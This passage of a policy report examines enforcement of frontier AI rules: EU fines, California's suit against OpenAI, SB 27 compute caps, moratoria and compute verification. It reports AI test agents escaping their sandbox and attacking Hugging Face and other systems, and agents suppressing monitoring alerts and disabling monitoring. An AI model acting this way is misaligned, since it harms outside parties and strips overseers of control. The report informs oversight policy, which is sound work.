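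Withdrawing a model from the market does not remove weights that people have already downloaded, and it does little to limit the developer's internal use. If the Commission had taken GPT-5.6 Sol off the EU market at the start of July, OpenAI could still have run the test that led to the intrusion.

The last step is a fine of up to 3% of the provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher once turnover passes €500 million. The Commission must find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a provider that ignores a request, gives misleading information, refuses access to a model or fails to make the required changes. Withholding evidence therefore carries the same maximum penalty as the violation it might hide. The provider can reply to the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice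 can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The first information requests

On the day these powers took effect, Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described Brussels as the world's top AI regulator, which is fair on paper. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later, on 24 August, under the title "Simple request for information".

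In EU competition cases, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request for information, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. The AI Act's article on fines also covers failure to answer, so providers would be unwise to treat requests under the Act as optional.

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, found the AI Office very cooperative before August. The office's requests suggest that it now expects providers to have checked whether their models count as general-purpose or pose systemic risk, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. It also expects them to have signed the Code or found another way to comply with its three chapters. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their heavier duties under Article 55.

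Answers to such questions can show that a company has the right documents, but the AI Office needs its own evaluators to find out whether a filter works. Its evaluation unit reportedly has 36 people, which would be fewer than four for each of ten providers. They would have to keep up with companies that release new models every few months, and AISI's Zero Energy range alone took five months to build.

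The AI Office can appoint outside experts, which helps, but someone at the office still has to understand their results. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened channels for complaints and for reports from whistleblowers and companies that build on the models. A small unit needs this information because it cannot inspect everything.

### What a fine costs a large developer

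California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. These fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law without risking one. New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $5.7 million an hour.

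| Maximum fine | Amount | Share of annual revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, one repeat violation | $3 million | 0.006% | 32 minutes |
| EU | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |

Suppose the developer could release a model two weeks early by skipping a promised test, and that this would bring $50 million in extra profit. A fine deters a company that thinks only about money if:

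chance of a fine × size of the fine > gain from the violation

At the EU maximum of $1.5 billion, a chance of about 3.3% of being fined is enough to offset a $50 million gain from breaking the rules, since 0.033 × $1.5 billion is roughly $50 million. If the Commission imposed only a tenth of the maximum, the chance would have to be one in three. Under SB 53, even if a fine were certain, it would take away only 2% of the gain for one violation, so California would have to prove 50 separate violations to remove the profit.

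The act does not specify how to count violations. If a company leaves a required assessment out of three system cards, as the Midas Project accuses OpenAI of doing, it might have committed one violation or three. The maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million.

The table compares fines with revenue, so it understates how much a $1.5 billion fine would hurt a developer that spends more than it earns. The California fine is negligible by any measure, and it can deter a developer only if being found in violation has other consequences.

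### Market access, lawsuits and reputation

Losing a market can cost more than a fine. If the EU supplied a fifth of this developer's revenue, eight weeks without European sales would cost about as much as the maximum EU penalty. The Commission would probably hesitate to cut off a model that many European businesses use, so the threat of losing the market is most credible for a new model that few customers depend on.

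Lawsuits can also target individuals whom the fines don't cover. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT. The state seeks damages, surrender of profits and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). An executive can treat a company's fine as a business expense, but will find a personal claim harder to dismiss. By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

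Reputation matters to companies that sell to banks, hospitals and governments. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a letter campaign in which 15 states publicly demanded answers from OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion. However, bad publicity deters companies only if the public finds out about incidents. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

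### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta already had some influence over OpenAI because he was one of the officials who approved its 2025 restructuring, under a binding agreement that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety (Politico's reporting, summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026)). In September 2026 he opened an investigation into the intrusion, and on 30 September he served the company with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information.

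According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI responded to the subpoena with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. It allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. On 16 November, 47 days after the subpoena, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

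The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also cites the part of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. It doesn't cite SB 53, whose reporting duty did not cover the intrusion. In later cases, a company that broke SB 53 might face a court order under the Unfair Competition Law as well as a fine, because that law bans "unlawful" practices.

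Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring that it did not provide. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), a summary of the complaint, reports an allegation that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI treats that document as voluntary, but if the claim succeeds, the framework will be enforceable under consumer law.

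Claims based on a company's promises would be a mixed blessing, because a company could protect itself from them by promising less, as it can under SB 53. The nuisance claim avoids this problem because it does not depend on a promise. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

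The nuisance claim is also more uncertain. OpenAI can argue that its models attacked particular companies and did not interfere with a right shared by the whole community. The complaint responds that any product connected to the internet could be at risk next time. A judge may find this too broad, since much the same is true of careless non-AI software companies. The complaint is stronger where it describes other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including on foreign government databases with health information, because these suggest a continuing danger rather than a single accident.

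### The remedies California seeks

The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly, surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

The penalty for two defendants comes to $5,000 per violation, far less than the maximum under SB 53, but the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The table uses figures from the complaint, as Xinhua and Headwaters Wire report them.

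| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control during testing | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each action in the attack | 17,600 | $88 million |

A court might well refuse to treat each step of an attack as a separate business practice. Misleading statements could produce larger total penalties because they can reach many people. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

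Profits may be hard to identify because OpenAI never sold the research prototype involved in the intrusion, although it did sell GPT-5.6 Sol. The court orders, which have no equivalent in SB 53, are probably the most important remedy, since they could require specific safeguards in OpenAI's tests and make the company answerable to a judge for keeping them.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals, and that it would continue to work constructively with Bonta's office. In August, OpenAI had also announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and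 additional monitoring, according to Xinhua.

The claim of unfair treatment has some basis, since Anthropic's models broke into three real systems and Bonta has not announced a similar suit against Anthropic. But a prosecutor may start with the worst case, and OpenAI's attack was by far the larger. The new safeguards are a better defence against an order than against a penalty, because they do not change what happened in July. The state can answer even that defence with a report cited in its complaint. According to Boone, OpenAI said in the report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

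*California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety". The accusations are still unproven, and the case has barely begun. It may take years, and by then OpenAI will be testing very different models.

### Judging a technical safeguard

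The complaint alleges that OpenAI lacked or neglected several safeguards. Each allegation raises a technical question that the court can't answer from the company's public statements.

| Allegation | Evidence needed to judge it | A possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| The test environment was flawed and exploitable | Network settings and results of earlier attempts to break out | The agents found a flaw that nobody knew about |
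| OpenAI left out or removed protections during experiments | Who approved this, and which other controls were in place | Tests of a model's full abilities require it |
| OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs for weeks | The alerts, who saw them and what they did | The signs are obvious only in hindsight |
| OpenAI broke its own internal policies | The policies in force in July, and monitoring logs | The policies allowed exceptions for research |

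The second defence has some merit, because a court order that banned tests without safeguards would make it much harder to measure what a model can do. But removing the filters is careless if the test environment and monitoring aren't strong enough to replace them. The allegation that OpenAI learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face, days later, is therefore more damaging than the missing filters.

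A regulator needs staff who can examine such evidence. The complaint names eight lawyers besides Bonta, but they will need engineers or outside experts to reconstruct the test environment and check whether an alert should have gone off. New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire only this year. States could share evaluators, which would make particular sense for California, New York and Illinois because their laws are so similar.

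The staff also need access to the records. The Commission can demand documents and source code before it accuses anyone of a violation. Bonta had to rely on a subpoena and then a lawsuit, in which the state can ask the court to compel OpenAI to produce evidence. Going through a court protects companies from excessive demands, but it is slow. Almost four months passed between OpenAI's public admission in July and the complaint, which still describes the full extent of the incidents as unknown.

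Access to information about past incidents affects how much care the law can reasonably expect. Bonta compared AI to cars and toys, telling a press conference "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). "Proper" is close to "reasonable care" in negligence law. SB 53 does not impose a general duty to take reasonable care with frontier models, although the vetoed SB 1047 would have.

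One classic test comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1947 that a precaution is required if its burden is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. In symbols:

B < P × L

Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 40 losses of control leads to an attack on an outside company, and that each attack does $10 million of damage. Better monitoring would prevent half the attacks and cost $5 million.

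| Incidents counted | Expected attacks | Expected damage | Damage the monitoring would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.675 | $6.75 million | $3.4 million |
| 80 | 2 | $20 million | $10 million |

The monitoring looks too expensive based on the 27 incidents that OpenAI had disclosed, but it is clearly worth buying based on all 80. A regulator that sees only the public incidents could therefore excuse a company for omitting a precaution that the full record would justify. This cost-benefit test works tolerably well for intrusions that happen often enough to count, but it is less reliable for catastrophes, because nobody knows their probability and the possible loss is enormous.

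OpenAI's point about other laboratories is also relevant to reasonable care. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on prompts to restrain them. If so, OpenAI's methods may have been normal for the industry. That would help its defence but shouldn't decide the matter, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution that is available and cheap. In a 1932 case about barges lost in a storm, Hand held a tugboat company responsible for not carrying working radios, even though most tugboat companies did not supply them.

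Technical standards would spare courts from repeating this analysis in every case. A standard for testing a model's hacking abilities could require that no route to the internet exists unless a named person opens it, that someone tries to break out of the test environment before the test begins, and that any unexpected outgoing connection stops the run. An inspector can check all three from settings and logs. If a model escaped through an unknown flaw, a company that had followed the standard would have a strong defence, while one that had ignored it would have to show that its own precautions were at least as good.

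## Rules that limit development when safeguards fall short

A standard for safe testing assumes that a competent developer can make the test safe, but for some risks nobody knows which safeguards would be enough. One example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do most of the work of building their successors, which then build better ones. The developer would be relying on alignment training it cannot guarantee and on monitoring that gets harder with each generation, and its staff would have less and less time to check the results. If no known safeguard brings such a risk below the threshold, the developer can limit the risk only by holding back, and a rule can require it to do so.

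The table lists four kinds of limit, from mildest to strictest.

| Limit | What a developer may not do | What someone has to check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required safeguard | Train or use a model without a stated protection | Whether the protection works | The shutdown ability in California's SB 1047 |
| Approval first | Release or use a model before a regulator agrees | The developer's evidence of safety | Approval of new medicines |
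| Limits on computing power or AI-run research | Put too much computing power into research, or use a new model for it too soon | Computation by purpose, and dates | California's SB 27 |
| Moratorium | Carry out the banned kind of development at all | Whether anyone is doing it | California's SB 11 |

An approval rule keeps a model out of use until the regulator approves it, so an understaffed regulator delays useful products. If the regulator can only suspend models, they go ahead without waiting for approval, and an understaffed regulator lets dangerous ones through. An approval rule that covers only releases would also do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the company before any release.

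### From SB 1047 to AB 1

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) passed both houses in late August. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, developers had to be able to shut down the model and every copy they controlled. They could not release the model, or use it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if doing so created an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

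An inspector could have checked the shutdown ability by asking for a drill. The limit on release would have been harder to verify because the bill set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable". The developer would have had to interpret the term first, and a court might have made the final decision.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it selected models by size and cost when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. SB 53, the disclosure law that followed, omits both the limit on release and the shutdown requirement. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a draft of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model, but not to have that ability. The final act does not list the ability to shut down a model among the subjects a framework must cover. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New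 York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the act after the technology industry lobbied them.

On 7 December 2026, the first day of the new session, legislators took up stricter rules again. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarises AB 1, which would rewrite SB 53. Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it. They would have to report incidents like last summer's within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers, which would remove the conflict of interest in a company picking its own auditor.

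The bill would also change who is covered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, notes that the bill lowers the threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, the figure the EU uses, and treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, whatever its revenue. This definition would include well-funded laboratories with no product, which have lighter duties under SB 53.

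AB 1 would let the California Office of Emergency Services order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The bill does not require approval in advance. The power to suspend would affect a company's internal work more than the European Commission's power to take a model off the market, which has little effect on internal use. Through the evaluators, the office could learn when it needed to act and later check that the company had obeyed.

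### SB 27's limits on AI research

SB 27, from Senator Josh Becker, would slow development even if no one had found a particular model to be dangerous. It applies to "very large" developers, defined as those that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, give the fullest account of it in *Analyzing SB 27*.

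The bill would impose two limits from 1 April 2027. The first would cap the share of a developer's computing power that may go to frontier research and development, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. The second is a waiting period after the last change to a model's weights. During that time, the developer could train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work, but not to automate frontier research. The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the wait blank.

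An example with invented figures shows what the cap would do. Suppose a developer's total computing power triples every year, and 60% of it goes to research. A cap of 40% cuts research computing by a third. The developer returns to its old level once its total has grown by half:

3^*t* = 1.5, so *t* = ln 1.5 / ln 3 ≈ 0.37 years

The cap therefore delays the developer once, by about four and a half months, after which its research computing grows as fast as before. To hold research computing level, the state would have to lower the cap by about a quarter every three months, reaching 13% after a year. It might do so, since The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the emergency office would adjust the caps quarterly.

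A developer could also meet a percentage cap by buying more chips. If it uses 60 of its 100 units of computing power for research, adding 50 units for customers lowers research's share to 40%. This is a good reason to prefer an absolute limit, though an absolute limit is harsher on a growing company. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, a well-known pseudonymous commentator, likes AB 1 but worries about the fractional caps in SB 27.

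The waiting period slows development proportionally more as research gets faster. Suppose work on each generation of models cannot start until the previous one exists, and the rule adds a three-month wait. If a generation takes a year to build, the wait extends that to 15 months, an increase of 25%. If automation has cut the work to one month, the wait extends it to four months, an increase of 300%. Lifland and colleagues therefore want both the cap, for its immediate effect, and the wait, for the period after AI has taken over the research.

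The waiting period restarts whenever a model's weights change, so it could also discourage companies from fixing safety flaws. A company that fixed a flaw in an older model would have to stop using the fixed version for research, while the flawed version remained available. An exception for safety fixes would solve this, but evaluators would have to check that each update only fixed safety flaws.

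#### Ways around the limits

Lifland and colleagues are most worried about the exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 operations. They think training methods are probably improving so quickly that a new model below that threshold could outperform the larger, older ones that the waiting period allows.

How soon the exemption becomes a problem depends on how fast training methods improve. If they became three times as efficient each year, it would take about two years for a model just under the threshold to match one trained with 10^26 operations today, so a wait of several months would still matter. The exemption defeats the rule only if progress is much faster than that, or if developers can train small models on the outputs of large ones. Since the bill is meant for a time when AI greatly speeds up progress, removing the exemption seems wise.

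The bill has other gaps. A start-up below the spending threshold could use a very large developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the results might reach that developer. The bill also counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. An Nvidia H100 can perform roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. If a company uses half its chips for research at 16 bits and half for customers at 8 bits, and all are equally busy, research takes 50% of its chip-hours but only 33% of its operations. Under a 40% cap, the company would break the law if research were measured by chip-hours but comply if it were measured by operations.

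The bill would require monthly public reports on how developers divide their computing power, but independent verification would not begin until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, according to Lifland and colleagues, the regulator could not audit the figures itself. AB 1's evaluators could provide some of the missing verification if both bills pass and the evaluators are allowed to inspect computing records.

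Violations would cost up to $1 million a day or an unspecified percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is less than 1% of a day's revenue, so the deterrent depends on what the percentage is.

From July 2027, the emergency office could impose further measures, such as a minimum share of computing power for safety. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reports that the office would first need certain regulatory findings. The April start is ambitious because the session does not start in earnest until 4 January, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, and a California law that takes effect within months normally has to pass as an urgency measure, with a two-thirds vote in each house. Congress could also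 preempt the bill, because the bill regulates development directly.

### Moratoria

Mowshowitz calls SB 11 an outright moratorium. It appears to be Senator Jerry McNerney's bill to temporarily pause work on recursive self-improvement. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that combines a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI with safety standards and emergency shutdown plans.

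A moratorium must define the activity it bans. Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies. A ban on any use of AI to build AI would therefore stop nearly all current work, while a ban on research "without human intervention" would allow a company to continue if someone merely clicked to approve each step. A workable rule would have to fall between the two. For example, it could ban agents from choosing experiments and changing a frontier model's training on their own, which inspectors could check from permissions and logs.

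A pause can lose some of its effect when it ends. If chip purchases continue during a one-year moratorium and the stock triples, developers resume with three times the computing power and possibly a backlog of ideas, so they immediately make up some of the lost progress. The year would be worthwhile only if safety researchers used it well or if the restart were gradual.

*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes the strictest proposal, a federal bill from September that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. No one can test whether a model is superintelligent before it is built, so the department would have to enforce the ban using something it can measure earlier, such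 as computation or how much of the research is automated.

### What companies have promised about pausing

Limits on development began as voluntary promises by companies, before any legislature tried to impose them. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up. The Seoul commitments of 2024 contained a similar promise.

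In February 2026, Anthropic turned the strictest parts of its promise into recommendations for the whole industry, because pausing alone would favour less careful developers. Each company may prefer a general pause to a race but still prefer racing to pausing alone, so a promise to pause alone is the most likely to be broken when keeping it becomes expensive. A promise to pause if named competitors also did would be stronger than a recommendation, although companies that agree to slow down may breach competition law.

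OpenAI's voluntary framework requires a halt at the Critical level, but the halt can be very short because it ends once the company has specified adequate safeguards, even if nobody has shown that they work. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after confirming its Critical rating. The safeguards may have been ready by then, but the framework required only OpenAI's agreement.

Anthropic's recent conduct has been more cautious than its written policy might suggest. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. Heads of other large AI companies added their support within days, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Anthropic's six-week delay followed in November, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz,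 2026) describes it as a delay to training. Delaying training is more useful than delaying release, because staff could still use a finished model before its release. But Anthropic set the length of the delay itself and will also decide whether to extend it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes principles for legislation. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these include risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier in general. A law based on these principles would remove the fear of pausing alone, at least among the companies it covers.

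### The arguments over disclosure and restriction

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the three state laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The best case for going no further is that the technology changes faster than legislators can learn about it. A badly designed cap on development can delay a medical discovery or push research into a form that is harder to monitor, which is worse than the unnecessary paperwork created by a badly designed disclosure rule. Disclosure also gives legislators the information they would need to write a stricter law later.

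Bauer-Kahan points out that much of what the public knows about the loss-of-control incidents in the summer of 2026 came from companies' voluntary reports, even though SB 53 had passed a year earlier. Better reporting rules would fix that, but a company could still disclose a serious risk accurately and continue development.

Ziosi and colleagues argue that disclosure needs public bodies that can check it. Verification lets honest companies prove that they are careful, and it gives any future limit a factual basis. California has begun to build this capacity. Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent safety assessments (Manteca Bulletin, *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*). Sceptics can answer that safety evaluation barely exists as a profession. News From The States (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing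 us all* that lawmakers were still learning about the job and its pitfalls.

Even good evaluators need a rule that takes effect when they find a problem. No law attached any consequence to METR's finding about automated research at Anthropic.

Supporters of SB 27 argue mainly that it would gain time. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass human AI researchers during 2027, and one member of their group puts the median date in May. They hope the bill could gain "quite optimistically, a year or so" for safety research and for federal and international agreements. Their forecast may well be too early, as forecasts from people who study a danger sometimes are. If so, a cap can be loosened later, but waiting risks imposing it after recursive self-improvement has begun, when it may be useless.

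If AI speeds up medicine, slowing its development means that some people will die who could have been saved. Amodei writes in his essay that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure just a few years later. SB 27 reduces this harm by letting developers sell their newest models to hospitals and laboratories during the waiting period, so it mostly delays the models after those. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely a catastrophe is without it, and the two sides disagree about that far more than they do about the bill's wording.

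Opponents also warn that limits will move development elsewhere. Amodei, who wants a slowdown, accepts that refusing to build AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. A leading country can stay ahead if its delay is shorter than its lead, but DeepSeek's R1 caught up with OpenAI's o1 within months, and Lifland and colleagues hope for a year's delay. Followers learn from the leader's published ideas and model outputs, so they would slow down somewhat too. This is still the objection that SB 27 addresses least well, which is why its supporters see the bill as a step towards wider agreements. Development could also move within the United States. Companies already train models in data centres in other states, and a court might have to decide whether California can limit computation in Texas.

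The last objection is that strict rules protect the companies that can afford them. Mowshowitz replies that both bills place their meaningful restrictions on frontier laboratories, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at a disadvantage. This is convincing for companies well below the thresholds, but less so for a challenger that has just passed $1 billion in research spending and has few customers. If it uses 90 of its 100 units of computing power for research, a 40% cap would cut its research computing by more than half. A rival with 1,000 units that uses 400 for research would lose nothing. The legislature could avoid this by exempting a fixed amount of research computing from the cap.

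Political support for restrictions has grown. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that Newsom and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, both support new measures. Attorney General Bonta sponsors AB 1 and SB 27. But this general support may not last once lawmakers choose specific numbers, and the most important numbers in SB 27 are still blank.

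### Measuring computation and checking other countries

All limits on computing power need a way to measure it, and some of the tools are much further along than others.

| Tool | What it can show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's records of computing jobs | Which jobs ran, on which chips, for how long | In daily use for scheduling and billing, but with no agreed definition of research |
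| Inspectors who compare those records with chips and staff accounts | Whether the monthly report is true | Feasible now with the developer's cooperation |
| Power meters and satellite images | Whether a large data centre exists and is busy | Mature, but unable to separate research from customer service |
| Records of chip sales | Who should own how many chips | Partly in use for export controls; smuggling leaves gaps |
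| Re-running recorded pieces of a training run | Whether the developer trained the model it declared | Research stage |
| Chips that record or restrict their own use | What a chip did, even without a trusted owner | Mostly proposals and prototypes |

Sorting computation by purpose is the hardest part of enforcing the cap, even when a company cooperates. Agents that design experiments run on the same chips and perform the same kinds of operations as agents that answer customers. Inspectors would need to know who started each job and where its results went, so how well they could enforce the cap would depend on the quality of the company's logs.

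Inspectors cannot count on cooperation from other countries. California has no power to inspect a data centre in China, and no treaty gives anyone else the power to inspect frontier training. Barrett reports that in September technology executives urged the United Nations to act. An international agreement would probably rely first on monitoring chips and electricity use, because both are hard to hide in large amounts.

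By the earlier estimate, a run of 10^26 operations takes 69 million H100 chip-hours, so a country would need about 32,000 chips to finish one in 90 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, the chips would draw about 45 megawatts. That is enough power for a small city, and anyone watching power lines and cooling equipment would notice it. A run of 10^25 operations over the same period would need only 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts, and would fit unnoticed in part of an ordinary commercial data centre.

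Newer chips reduce both figures, and a developer could spread the work over several sites. A treaty with a limit near 10^25 would therefore need inspectors inside ordinary data centres, with access to records that companies and armed forces regard as secret. Governments have accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear and chemical plants, but only after years of negotiation, and inspectors can recognise uranium more easily than a training run.
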